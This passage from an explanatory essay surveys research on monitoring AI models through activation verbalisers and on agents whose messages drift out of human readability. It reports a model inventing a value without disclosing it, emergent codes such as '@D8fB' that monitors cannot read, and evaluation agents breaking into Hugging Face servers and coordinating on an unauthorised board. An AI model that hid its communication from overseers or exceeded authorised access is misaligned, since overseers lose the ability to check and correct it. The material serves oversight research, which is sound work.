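Even that 18 per cent gain came mostly from wording. When Denamganaï paraphrased the true account and left the rival accounts unchanged, the reconstructor's gain fell to 2 per cent, indistinguishable from zero. The judge's gains held up, at 12.5 per cent for Qwen and about 25 per cent for Gemma, so the descriptions did give the judge a little real information about the claims. From the transcript, the judge still gained 92 per cent.

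The judge made some use of what it read, since its score rose to 0.976 when Denamganaï added a made-up word, "zorblax", to both the description and the true account. Its near-perfect results with transcripts are less impressive than they look, because the filter had already removed most of the rival accounts that a reader of the transcript might believe. A much smaller model that only checks whether one text implies another gained 63 per cent from the transcripts, so most of the differences must have been easy to spot.

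### How much one low score proves

These numbers don't show whether the verbaliser left out the missing details or the single hidden state never contained them. Denamganaï argues that the hidden state demonstrably carries detail from the conversation, but the probe, which reads the hidden state rather than the description, gained only 17 per cent with the original wording and 5 per cent with the paraphrase. A probe trained for a particular question might have found more than this general-purpose one, but these results don't establish that the hidden state contained the details that separate the accounts.

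Reading one vector is also a harsher test than normal use. The method's developers advise reading descriptions from many tokens and looking for recurring themes. Bazzani and Mossing found that the best way to combine vectors depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the runs in which it invented a value without disclosing it. Descriptions of the averaged hidden states from the invented passage indicated that the value was fake more often than descriptions of a single state did. But when they looked for a secret word that showed up mostly at one token, averaging made the descriptions worse.

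Lek and colleagues got a more encouraging result with their pairs of closely related passages, such as the two that differ only in who lent whom a book. They asked a judge about one passage, giving it the description of either that passage or the other one. Before the main training, the correct answer was typically two to three times as probable with the right description as with the wrong one. After a few hundred training steps, it was typically 3 to 11 times as probable. So training for reconstruction can add fine detail to descriptions, even though it never compares one description with another.

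Both measures may count harm from the wrong description as help from the right one, because a wrong description can mislead a judge as well as fail to help it. Denamganaï acknowledges this, and some of the reconstructor's floors were below 0.5. If the wrong descriptions did mislead the judge, the right ones helped it by even less than 12 per cent.

The samples are also small. For Qwen, the judge's gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 19 per cent, and the test used only one autoencoder for each of two fairly small open models. Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude might do better, but nobody has published this test on them. No person read the descriptions in the test, and a person might notice things the judge missed.

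In other ways the lineups were easier than real monitoring. The judge knew that one account was true and only had to find it. In practice, a monitor may read a single claim that could be true or false, and needs a fixed rule for when to believe it. The false accounts also came from a model that edited true ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reader would catch the verbaliser's own inventions.

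### Looking for a private code

The judge might also have done badly because the verbaliser had put the details into a code that only its own reconstructor could read, like the swap of "trademark" and "copyright". Denamganaï tested for such a code by exchanging the reconstructors. Gemma's reconstructor read the Qwen verbaliser's descriptions, turned them and the candidate accounts into Gemma's vectors, and picked the closest match. It had never worked with that verbaliser, so it couldn't have learned any code the Qwen pair had developed.

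It did as well as Qwen's own reconstructor at choosing the true account, with a gain of 18.1 per cent against 17.8, and slightly better at identifying conversations. A private code therefore can't explain Qwen's poor results.

In the opposite exchange, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12 points more from Gemma's descriptions than Qwen's reconstructor did, which suggests that the Gemma pair shares some conventions that Qwen's reconstructor can't use. But when Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts, Qwen's reconstructor did 18 points better, and the paper does not explain why. Since both autoencoders did badly with rivals and only one showed signs of a private code, such a code is unlikely to be the main cause of the poor results.

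Denamganaï also had an outside model rewrite 60 descriptions without changing their meaning. This usually did little damage to the reconstruction, although Denamganaï had predicted it would do a lot. The typical rewrite moved the rebuilt vector only 2 per cent of the way toward the vector for a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15 per cent of the way, so the reconstructor relied more on word order than on the particular words. But about one in twenty rewrites moved the vector by over 25 per cent, and a reader could not tell from the text which ones these were.

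The descriptions in these experiments leave out most of what the monitor needs, though their words seem to have roughly their ordinary meanings. This differs from the failure in the proof, where the description contains everything the monitor needs but in the wrong words.

### Did the hint change the answer?

Denamganaï's other experiment concerned a fact about the model's processing, so a description could in principle give a monitor information that isn't in the transcript. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, first without a hint and then with one. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, the code of a supposedly hidden grading function, or an answer that the prompt said came from unauthorised access.

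Suppose Qwen answers B without a hint. If a professor then recommends D and Qwen answers D, the hint changed its answer. If the professor recommends B and Qwen answers B, the hint did not change its answer. Both transcripts show Qwen giving the letter a professor recommended. Only the run without the hint distinguishes the two cases, and no monitor saw that run. Each monitor had to choose between an account that attributed the answer to the hint and one that attributed it to the model's own knowledge.

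A monitor could score well using only the correct answers, without any information about the model. The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the others pointed to the model's own choice, which was usually right. On one set of questions, attributing the answer to the hint whenever the hint was wrong would have scored 0.82. Denamganaï therefore also scored the monitors on only the cases where the hint was wrong, because this strategy is useless there.

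The judge gained nothing from Qwen's descriptions there. No monitor that read the descriptions gained more than 8 per cent for either model, whichever cases Denamganaï counted. The descriptions were of hidden states at the token just before the answer, and none of the 465 for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. Descriptions of hidden states from the end of the hint did mention it, whether or not the hint later changed the answer.

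Denamganaï also trained a probe on labelled examples of the hidden states to separate the two kinds of case. On the two sets of questions, it scored 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. The Qwen scores may be slightly too high, because Denamganaï tried nine token positions and kept the best. But the Gemma test reused that position, and its scores were higher. So there is good evidence here, unlike in the lineups of true accounts and rivals, that the verbaliser left out something the vector contained.

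It is less certain what the probe detected. Denamganaï kept no cases in which the model rejected a hint that disagreed with its original answer. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise that disagreement rather than the hint's influence on the model. Information about the disagreement would still be useful to a monitor, but the descriptions left that out too.

The probe's success counts against Bazzani and Mossing's suggestion that hidden states may contain little about what a model would otherwise have done, but both results could be right. Their hint test used hidden states from the misleading hint itself, and Denamganaï's probe also did little better than chance at the end of the hint. The information may appear only just before the model answers.

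### Claims without an answer key

The hint experiment was possible because running the model again without the hint showed which account was true, but no rerun can show whether "the model plans to mislead the user" is true. Researchers call this general difficulty the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced it with the example of a model that predicts what cameras will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the pictures looked good whatever was really happening. The model might represent the tampering internally, but people who judge its answers by the pictures can't tell when to reward it for reporting the tampering.

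*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the simpler example of an AI weather reporter that answers questions from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. The developers have no measurements of sunshine, so they can't check its answers about sunshine directly. An honest reporter would give its best estimate, while another might give whatever answer the developers would accept. As long as the developers judge correctly throughout training, the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They differ only later, when the developers would get something wrong.

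Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee that a model learns the honest reporter, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't show that training usually produces the other reporter, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model.

A verbaliser does look inside the model, but its users need a way to check what it writes. To test descriptions of a model's plans, they would have to know the plans already. Šekrst and Geld argue that this undermines the developers' advice to treat descriptions as leads and confirm them by other means. They argue that the advice works for ordinary behaviour, but that for hidden goals there may be no other means. That is a little too pessimistic, because a lead can point to something people can check. References to Russian, for example, led Anthropic's researchers to the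 faulty training data. Without something to check, a lead remains a guess even if it recurs often.

Denamganaï proposes creating the internal state deliberately, so that researchers know the correct answer. They could add a vector that pushes the model toward a certain persona while keeping the transcript the same. A monitor given only the transcript would have to guess, so any monitor that did better than chance must have used information from the hidden state. The researchers would still need separate evidence that the vector had produced the intended state, which they could get, for example, by letting the model continue writing and judging the results.

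## Channels designed so that their messages can be read

Verbalisers try to translate vectors that nobody designed for reading, but researchers can also design the channel to make its messages easier to read. LangGround trains agents to send vectors that resemble English sentences. ThoughtComm replaces hidden states with a smaller set of variables and labels each one with the agents that share it.

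### Pulling messages toward sentences

Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, first had GPT-4 agents play their games while communicating in English. They recorded what each agent saw, did and wrote, which gave between 1,893 and 2,550 examples per game. An OpenAI model then turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions.

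Small networks then learned the same games by trial and error, sending each other vectors of 256 numbers. Whenever an agent's observation and action matched a recorded example, training also pulled its message $c$ toward the embedding $e$ of GPT-4's sentence:

$$L=L_{RL}+\lambda\sum\big[1-\cos(c,e)\big]$$

The first term falls as the reward rises. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the weight $\lambda$ is too high, the agents don't learn the game, and if it is too low, their messages don't resemble the sentences. To read a message, the program looks up the recorded sentence with the closest embedding, so like the translator for the two cars, it can only return phrases on its list.

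In one game, three agents search a 5-by-5 grid for a stationary prey, and all of them must reach it within 20 steps. In the harder version, agents can't see the prey until they are on its square. In the other game, three agents look for five bombs in five rooms. Each agent carries wire cutters in two of the three colours, so some bombs need more than one agent.

LangGround teams, whose messages can be read, did about as well as the best other methods in the search game and finished the bomb game in fewer steps. Better communication may not explain these results, because imitating GPT-4's sentences also affects how an agent represents its surroundings. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that learning to describe observations in words improved agents' play even when they had no communication channel.

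### What a similarity of 0.8 leaves open

The agents' messages had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.82 with GPT-4's sentences for the same situations. The sentences the program looked up had BLEU scores of 42 to 52 out of 100. Li and colleagues did not compute either measure for other methods, reasoning that the scores would be at chance.

But chance could be high, because all the sentences are about the same small game. Suppose an agent always sent the average $\bar e$ of the $n$ sentence embeddings, whatever it saw. If each embedding $e_i$ has length 1 and the average cosine between two of them is $s$, the agent would score

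$$\frac1n\sum_i\frac{e_i\cdot\bar e}{\|\bar e\|}=\|\bar e\|=\sqrt{s}.$$

With $s=0.66$, this message would score 0.81 while carrying no information, so the cosine alone can't show whether messages are informative. The real agents' messages did carry information, since they formed clusters that matched the agents' situations. For example, one cluster came from agents at position (0, 3) with no prey in sight, and the closest sentence was "moving down from (0, 3)".

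Cosine similarity can also miss errors in the details. Li and colleagues trained agents without placing the prey on four of the squares, then tested them on those squares. Their example message for prey at (1, 3) gives the right location, but the one for prey at (1, 1) gives (1, 0). The average cosine was 0.81 for both locations. On a larger grid, they provided sentences for only some situations and tested the agents in the others. The cosine was 0.67 when three quarters of the situations had sentences, but 0.30 when half did.

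A vector may carry more information than the sentence it is translated into, even when that sentence is correct. A message of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 with $e$ can be written as $0.8e+0.6r$, where $r$ is a vector of length 1 at right angles to $e$. The message $0.8e-0.6r$ has the same cosine. If no other sentence is closer to either message, the program will translate both as "moving down from (0, 3)". A receiver could still tell them apart and treat one as "the square to my left is empty" and the other as "I haven't looked". There are 255 independent directions at right angles to $e$, and the reward term favors using them to carry useful information that the sentence leaves out.

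Even with a cosine of 1, a vector could carry extra information in its length, which the cosine ignores. The agents also learn when to send a message, so silence can carry information too. Removing this choice hurt LangGround more than it hurt a similar system trained without sentences.

None of this shows that LangGround's agents use the extra room in their vectors. Researchers could test this by replacing each message with the exact embedding of the sentence it translates to. If the team then did worse, the original vectors must have carried something the sentences left out.

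The sentences can be wrong too. Li and colleagues print an exchange in which a GPT-4 agent says it is moving to Room 5 to help with a bomb, although Room 5 isn't connected to the room it is in. If examples like this stay in the training data, agents will learn to send vectors that translate into false statements.

### Playing with a stranger

LangGround was meant mainly to let agents work with partners they had not trained with. Li and colleagues put two trained agents in a team with one GPT-4 agent and translated the messages in both directions. For comparison, they used agents whose vectors had no link to English (aeComm) and agents with no channel. The table shows the average number of steps each team needed, so lower is better.

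| Team | Search, nearby squares visible | Search, own square only | Bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three LangGround agents | 4.3 | 10.9 | 22.0 |
| Three GPT-4 agents | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| Two LangGround, one GPT-4 | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Two aeComm, one GPT-4 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Two without a channel, one GPT-4 | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

With GPT-4 as a partner, LangGround beat aeComm in both search games and lost to it in the bomb game. Each team played only 24 games and the results varied widely, so all three differences could be due to chance. This comparison matters most because aeComm's messages should have been meaningless to GPT-4. Without a clear difference between the two, the test gives little evidence that LangGround's agents and GPT-4 understood each other.

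No people took part either. An earlier paper, *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022), tested a different design with human partners, in which agents choose from a fixed set of learned symbols. People learned the agents' code faster and better when related symbols had related vectors than when every symbol was equally different from all the others.

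### Words and shorter codes

Toquebiau and colleagues trained agents to send words instead of vectors. A simple program described what each agent saw, such as the direction of the prey, and the agents learned to produce and interpret these descriptions while learning the tasks. These agents did better on all five tasks than agents that sent vectors, and their messages averaged 1.19 words or other tokens.

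The researchers also built their own version of LangGround, with messages of only four numbers. On one task, agents using it did no better than agents with no channel. When the researchers formed teams from agents trained in separate runs, performance fell about as much as it did for agents whose vectors had no link to language. If matching the same descriptions had given every run the same code, mixing the agents should have done less harm. Four numbers may be too few, so the result might not hold for the original LangGround, which uses 256.

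Words also made it easy to test how agents respond to messages. Toquebiau and colleagues placed agents in an empty grid and gave them messages that prey lay in a particular direction. The agents generally became more likely to move that way, though the effect was unclear for "west" because they already tended to go left. This is direct evidence that the agents act on the words in roughly their ordinary sense, at least until further training for reward changes how they use them.

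*Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps LangGround's sentences but cuts each message from 8,192 bits to 32. A separate network turns the 32 bits into a vector, and training pulls that vector toward the sentence. The shorter message leaves much less room for hidden content, but picking one of the 1,893 recorded sentences takes under 11 bits, so 21 bits remain for anything else.

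Du and colleagues report higher similarity and BLEU scores than LangGround's in every game. Their LangGround figures match those Li and colleagues published, except that the labels of the two search games are swapped. With the labels corrected, the BLEU scores in the easier search game are 54 and 52, which is no clear difference.

### Recovering shared variables

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, don't try to make vectors resemble sentences. Their system, ThoughtComm, joins the agents' hidden states into one long vector $H$ and treats it as the product of a list of unknown variables $Z$, which they call latent thoughts:

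$$H=f(Z)$$

In the paper's example, two agents are choosing how to get to an airport. One cares about speed and luggage and picks a car, while the other cares about speed and punctuality and picks a train. Speed is a shared thought, and luggage and punctuality are private ones.

The theory assumes that $f$ is invertible, so that the hidden states determine the thoughts exactly, and that it is twice differentiable. It uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in $H$ changes when each thought changes, to describe which agent holds which thought. If an entry is always zero, that thought never affects that number. The effects of the thoughts must also vary enough from case to case to be told apart. The recovered model must be sparse, with no more non-zero entries in any row of its Jacobian than the true model has in that row.

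Under these and one further condition, Zheng and colleagues prove three results for any two agents:

1. The thoughts they share can be recovered without mixing in either agent's private thoughts.
2. Each agent's private thoughts can be recovered without mixing in any of the other agent's.
3. The pattern of zeros in the Jacobian can be recovered, apart from the order of the columns. This pattern shows which agents hold which thoughts.

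Zheng and colleagues describe these results as holding up to a permutation, meaning that the thoughts may be recovered in a different order. But the first two results separate only groups of thoughts, not the individual thoughts within them. If two agents share both speed and cost, the theorem allows the recovered variables to be two different mixtures of them, as long as neither mixture includes a private thought. They acknowledge that recovering every thought individually is impossible without stronger assumptions.

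### A shared variable without a name

A small example shows why even a perfectly separated thought has no name. Let $z_1$ be how much speed matters and $z_2$ how much punctuality matters, both positive. Suppose that each agent's hidden state is a single number:

$$h_1=z_1,\qquad h_2=z_1z_2$$

If $z_1=2$ and $z_2=3$, the states are 2 and 6. The first variable affects both agents and the second affects only one. Replacing $z_1$ with $u=1/z_1$ changes the equations to $h_1=1/u$ and $h_2=z_2/u$. The states and the pattern of sharing stay the same, but $u$ goes up when speed matters less. The numbers would also be the same if $z_1$ stood for cost instead of speed. An analyst who knows only that both agents share the variable therefore can't tell whether it stands for speed or cost, or whether a higher value means that speed or cost matters more or less. To name the variable, the analyst would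 have to find out which questions change it, or change it and see what the agents do.

The same example shows how much the theorem's further condition matters. An analyst could treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ themselves as the two thoughts. This fits the data perfectly and is sparser than the truth, with two non-zero entries instead of three, yet it implies that the agents share nothing. The theorem rules it out only through a condition that links the recovered model to the true $f$. Zheng and colleagues call this condition "mild", but nobody can check it without knowing the true thoughts. (This particular shortcut needs as many thoughts as there are numbers in the hidden states, and ThoughtComm uses fewer thoughts than that with language models.)

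In tests on artificial data with known variables, the method separated shared variables from private ones, and a version without the sparsity penalty did not. With language models, the true variables are unknown, so Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy on maths problems instead. An autoencoder extracted the variables, and a small network turned the ones relevant to each agent into a vector placed before its next prompt. Three agents debated for two rounds. Across five models, ThoughtComm beat a system of fine-tuned debaters by an average of 12 percentage points on the MATH competition problems and 2 points on the easier GSM8K.

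These gains don't show that the agents read each other's thoughts. The agents also exchanged ordinary text, and Zheng and colleagues report no test with thoughts taken from a different question. That test showed how little some cache-passing systems communicate. Accuracy hardly changed when they used 16 added vectors instead of one, which could mean that one vector is enough or that the vectors' contents matter little. Zheng and colleagues also don't report what any variable recovered from a language model stands for.

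ThoughtComm did worse than text on creative and open-ended problems, co-author Zijian Li says in *Mind meld* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, a university involved in the work. Li adds that ThoughtComm's variables may be less interpretable than language on such problems.

### Text beside the vectors

ThoughtComm's agents produce a readable debate, but it contains only part of what they communicate to each other. Other systems deliberately split communication between text and vectors. Liu reports that the field has settled on text where people need to oversee the work, such as for final answers and justifications, and on vectors for the steps in between.

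Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyLaT*, trained a small Llama model to send six vectors followed by a short written answer. The vectors are supposed to carry the reasoning. During training, the model processes each example twice, once writing the reasoning out in full and once producing the six vectors instead. Training then reduces the distance between the model's hidden states in the two versions, at the token just before the answer:

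$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\|h^l_{\text{text}}-h^l_{\text{vector}}\big\|$$

The sum covers all $L$ layers. In "My answer is A", for example, the comparison is made at "is".

Across eight sets of questions, agents using this system averaged 57.8 per cent accuracy and generated 72 tokens per question. Agents trained on the same data to write everything out averaged 58.4 per cent with 505 tokens. A version limited to vectors averaged only 50.3 per cent, so the short text improved accuracy substantially.

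The text and the vectors are linked in two ways. The model writes its answer after producing the vectors, so they can influence it, and the alignment loss trains them to prepare the model for the answer as the written reasoning would. But the loss compares hidden states at only one position, just before the answer. If the hidden state there mostly reflects which answer is coming, six vectors that encoded only "probably A" could match well. The vectors could also contain reasons that the written reasoning never mentions, as long as those reasons had little effect on the hidden state at that position.

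The receiving agent gets both the text answer and the vectors, but a person reads only the answer. Researchers could test which part the receiver follows by pairing the text from one question with the vectors from another. If the receiver followed the vectors, the text would be a poor guide to the message's effect. Even if it followed the text, a person reading it would know what the sender concluded but not why.

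An earlier system called SDE ties vectors and text more closely by sending the full text along with a record of how the model's hidden states changed as it wrote. The vectors therefore come from the same computation as the words, but they are worth sending only if they add information the words leave out. In Mou and colleagues' comparison, SDE averaged 47.6 per cent and ordinary text averaged 49.5 per cent.

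### Checking the plan instead of the messages

One argument for letting agents send messages that nobody can read comes from the open-agency approach to AI safety, in which some models propose plans, others test them, and people or further models decide which to carry out. On this view, the plans need to be understandable, but it matters less whether the discussion that produced them is. A plan has to specify concrete actions, which makes it readable to some extent, and evaluators can favour plans that come with clear explanations and hold up under scrutiny. English doesn't guarantee understanding, and it is a poor medium for much technical work; engineers designing a bridge, for example, also exchange drawings and numerical models.

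The bomb game shows why this argument is appealing. Suppose a team submits the plan "Alpha cuts red on Bomb 1, then Bravo cuts green". Anyone who has inspected the bomb can check the colours and their order without reading any vectors. The check works equally well if the agents' messages are meaningless, mistranslated or deliberately misleading.

The argument is weaker when the plan is concrete but its effects are hard to predict. A reviewer can read every line of a long computer program and still miss a flaw that its writers discussed among themselves. Agents such as the two cars never submit a plan, because they choose a new action at every step. And if the models that test plans can exchange unreadable messages with the models that write them, a favourable verdict may reflect those messages instead of the plan. The argument is strongest where the evaluator has no access to the private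 channel and can test the plan against facts that the planners don't control.

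## Agents that write in words and change what the words mean

LangGround trains vectors to resemble sentences. Agents built on language models can send sentences directly, and a person can read them without a translator. But the reader will understand them correctly only as long as the agents use words roughly as the reader does. The agents' reward may not depend on that, because a message succeeds if the other agent responds well to it, whatever an outsider would take it to mean.

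### Two bots that learned from each other

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues trained agents at Facebook to bargain in English. Two agents had to divide a few books, hats and balls. An item could be worth more to one agent than to the other, neither could see the other's values, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a network to imitate negotiations between people, then let copies of it negotiate with each other and trained them by trial and error to get better deals.

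The second stage made the agents much better negotiators. But when both copies learned from their conversations, their messages began to diverge from human language, as Andrea Baronchelli recounts in *Neuralese in plain English* (2026). In an exchange that newspapers reprinted widely, one bot used English words in a sentence with no English meaning, writing that balls "have zero to me to me to me" and repeating "to me" again and again.

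Training both sides together allows this because the reward depends only on the deal. Suppose one bot happens to repeat "to me" when bidding for more items, and the other happens to concede more in response. If they reach agreements that way instead of scoring zero, training will strengthen both habits. Nobody who reads ordinary English takes part, so the odd usage doesn't lower the reward. As with the rotated vectors, the sender's code and the receiver's interpretation can change together without changing any deal.

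Lewis and colleagues therefore trained only one of the bots and kept the other fixed as the model that had learned from human dialogue. If the trained bot began to swap "hats" and "balls", it would end up with the wrong items, because its partner would still interpret the words as people do.

Training with a fixed partner preserves only the distinctions that the partner responds to. If the partner reacts identically to "I need the hat" and "hat hat need", the reward does not favor the first. The learner may also find phrases that work on this partner because of a quirk in the partner's training but would not work on a person. Lewis and colleagues still listed more varied wording "without diverging from human language" as a problem for future work.

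### From a sentence to "@D8fB"

The Facebook bots' usage changed only after training changed their weights. Today's language models can pick up a new convention mid-conversation, because they read the earlier messages before writing the next one. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform for studying when this happens.

Their main task concerns a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that emits sounds and colours and is dangerously ill. One agent, the stranger, can observe the alien but knows nothing about its medicine. The other, the doctor, knows the medicine but has to rely on the stranger's reports. The Veyru deteriorates if the agents take too long to communicate. The post *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), from the research funder Schmidt Sciences, describes this task and also shows agents developing a code in a "Spot the Differences" game.

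The news report *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes agents that started in English. One instruction began as a full sentence and had shrunk to "@D8fB" several rounds later. The other agent still interpreted it and acted on it.

A short code can be precise. Choosing one of a thousand treatments takes about 10 bits. Five characters from an ordinary keyboard allow about 7.7 billion combinations, or 33 bits, and a sentence of 20 tokens can carry 300 bits or more. For a small, repeated task, most of an English sentence is redundant, so a team that is penalized for every second has good reason to drop the excess.

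Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that agents needed three things to develop a new code: pressure to be efficient, strong underlying models, and a "postmortem" stage between rounds in which they could agree on conventions. Nobody told the agents to write in code, and they had no reason to hide their messages.

It seems fair to call codes such as "@D8fB" small languages rather than shorthand for English, even though they grew out of English and cover very little. A reader can often restore an abbreviation such as "tmrw" from knowledge of English alone, but nobody could restore "@D8fB" that way. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also report that the codes were compositional and "morphologically productive", which means that agents could build new words from known parts. Someone who knows "un-" and "friend" can understand "unfriend" on first seeing it, whereas a list of fixed abbreviations doesn't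 help with an item that isn't on it.

These codes are much easier to interpret than the cars' vectors, though. They developed from readable sentences, and the agents had a stage for settling the rules, so an analyst with a complete log may find much of a code's vocabulary defined in it. New agents learned the codes from usage alone, including agents on weaker models that could not have invented them, which suggests a patient person could learn one too. But the codes are incomprehensible to someone who starts reading the transcript at a late round, as a monitor that samples messages often would.

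The same finding undermines the Facebook remedy. Adding a weaker model, or one whose weights never change, may not keep a team's messages readable, because a language model with fixed weights can still learn a code from the conversation. It would act as the fixed bot did only if it read each message without having seen the earlier ones.

Some developers deliberately train or select for shorter codes. *When LLMs Develop Languages* describes a system in which several models invent compact symbolic languages for reasoning, without regard to whether people can read them. The system keeps the languages that give correct answers with fewer tokens. Since tokens cost money, developers outside research will also have a reason to favor shorter codes.

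Other agents have become hard to read without such selection. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, reports on Emergence World, an experiment in which agents lived in simulated worlds for 16 days. In some worlds, up to half of all messages were indecipherable. This figure doesn't show that the agents wanted to exclude anyone, as the headline claims, and the GlossoGen agents produced unreadable messages when there was nobody to exclude.

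### Familiar words with local meanings

Many of the expressions from Emergence World are made of ordinary words. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a world where agents came to call independent reviewers "cold hands". Agents in another world wrote "the ledger remembers" to mean that an agent's past conduct could be held against it. Each phrase started with one agent and spread, and agents soon stopped explaining it.

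Baronchelli's own group studied the process in a controlled setting, where populations of ten agents played a guessing game with six featureless objects. Agents running on Qwen, a family of Chinese models, labelled the objects with words such as "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour. The researchers then ran 20 new populations. In the last 20 rounds, two agents from the same population used the same word for an object 63 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for two agents from different populations.

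Identical objects in two populations have no natural pairing, so the researchers matched them in whichever way made the words agree most. If two populations had used the same six words for different objects, this matching would have lined the words up, and agreement across populations would have been as high as within them. Agreement across populations was lower, so they must have settled on largely different words. A dictionary compiled from one population would be little use for reading another, even after an analyst had worked out which objects corresponded.

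Nor did every agent follow its own population's usage. Suppose each agent used the usual word for an object with probability $p$ and otherwise used a word that nobody else chose. Two agents would then agree with probability $p^2$, and

$$p=\sqrt{0.63}\approx0.79.$$

On that simple assumption, even a reader who had learned the local dictionary perfectly would find that it didn't cover about one use in five.

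The agents needed shared words to do well at the game, so it isn't surprising that they converged. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) makes this point about an earlier experiment by Ashery and colleagues, in which 24 agents met in random pairs and each chose a name from a list. A pair gained 100 points for choosing the same name and lost 50 for choosing different ones, and such payoffs are known to produce conventions. It is more informative that the populations converged on different words.

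Larger populations may be easier to predict. The same paper describes work by Flint and colleagues, who let agents choose between two competing words and simulated very large groups. Above a certain group size, repeated runs produced the same convention. That size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. If richer vocabularies behave the same way, a monitor might be able to predict a huge population's usage from the model the agents run on, but would have to learn the usage of each team of ten separately.

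Words can also spread by copying. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examined the usernames that agents invented when they edited a wiki, such as "Sector61ScoutJan12". The agents had no instructions about what to call themselves, yet 94 per cent of the pieces in their names had appeared in earlier names. If a fifth of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too. A model in which agents copy pieces from the last 30 names, and occasionally invent one, reproduces this pattern. It also describes how people's first names go in and out of fashion. Widespread use of an expression among agents is therefore weak evidence that it is useful to them.

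### Reading "clean null"

Baronchelli's group also followed newly coined names through 2.56 million messages from simulated worlds and from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Most stayed local, but a few came into wider use. In one simulated town, agents called a claim a "clean null" if a proper test of it had shown no effect. An agent then built a grading tool that could return CLEAN_NULL as a result.

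A scientist reading the transcript would probably understand the phrase at once, since researchers call a finding of no effect a null result. That understanding would be roughly right, but what the result is worth depends on what the tool counts as a proper test. Suppose 30 per cent of the claims in the town are true. A thorough test that misses 5 per cent of real effects, and never reports a false one, leaves few true claims among its null results:

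$$\frac{0.3\times0.05}{0.3\times0.05+0.7}\approx2\%$$

If the tool accepts a single quick run that misses half of all real effects, the share is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.5}{0.3\times0.5+0.7}\approx18\%.$$

These numbers are invented, and Baronchelli doesn't say how strict the tool was. A reader who assumed the thorough test would be about eight times too confident in the result and couldn't detect the mistake from the message.

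Readers can see that they don't understand "@D8fB", but they get no such warning when a familiar word has a new meaning. An English speaker may confidently take the Spanish "embarazada", which means "pregnant", for "embarrassed". Reading more of the transcript may not help, because each sentence about the "red" object will make sense to somebody who thinks it is red. Readers can notice the error only when they expect something that doesn't happen, such as an agent choosing a red object over a blue one when both are grey. The fluent captions of the picture-game messages posed a similar risk, but a translator had added the false detail to those. Here the agents wrote the words themselves, so readers have even less reason to doubt them.

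Misreading a word matters more when agents use that word to run a tool. In the towns, an agent could propose a tool, and after a vote any agent could call it by name. Agents built 50 tools, and 29 of them were each used by at least eight of a town's ten agents. A reader who misunderstands a tool's name will also misunderstand what agents are doing when they call it.

A larger example outside the simulations comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which Baronchelli summarises, around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. One agent first used the name RESETWATCH in a message about a reset, and a second agent then gave the name to a system that logged each reset of their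 environment. Agents wrote HOLD or VETO when they wanted to stop or delay something that affected shared infrastructure. A reader can guess something from each of these terms, but "veto" normally implies a power to stop others, and only the agents' later actions can show whether a VETO stopped anybody.

Baronchelli recommends reading words alongside actions, and takes the idea from Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of many words lies in their use. With artificial agents, an analyst can also change the words and watch the effect. In the guessing game, the analyst could save a message, replace "red" with "green", send it to the same receiver and see whether the receiver picks a different object. Lowe and colleagues ran the same kind of test on symbols, and Cheng and colleagues ran it on caches. It is just as necessary for English, because without it the analyst knows what the words would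 mean from another speaker but not whether this receiver uses them that way, or at all.

### The case for text

Text is still easier to read than vectors, mainly because agents that write English begin with meanings they share with their readers. An analyst has to find only what has changed. Two networks trained from scratch provide no such starting point, and Andreas and colleagues needed hundreds of recorded human games to establish even a rough one. Most words in most messages will presumably keep their usual meanings, because if an agent changed them all at once, its partner wouldn't understand it either.

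Text is also open to many more readers. Running an activation verbaliser requires the model's weights and a trained copy of the model, but anyone who can read can check a transcript for problems. METR's investigators could find RESETWATCH in the message board's records without access to any hidden states. More readers will catch more careless errors, but they help less with "clean null", because people who read the phrase in its ordinary sense will tend to make the same mistake unless one of them has looked at the tool.

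And because ordinary usage is on record, drift from it can be measured. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, did this for 42 forums on Moltbook. For every pair of forums, they compared $P$ and $Q$, the frequencies with which each forum used 10,000 common words, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

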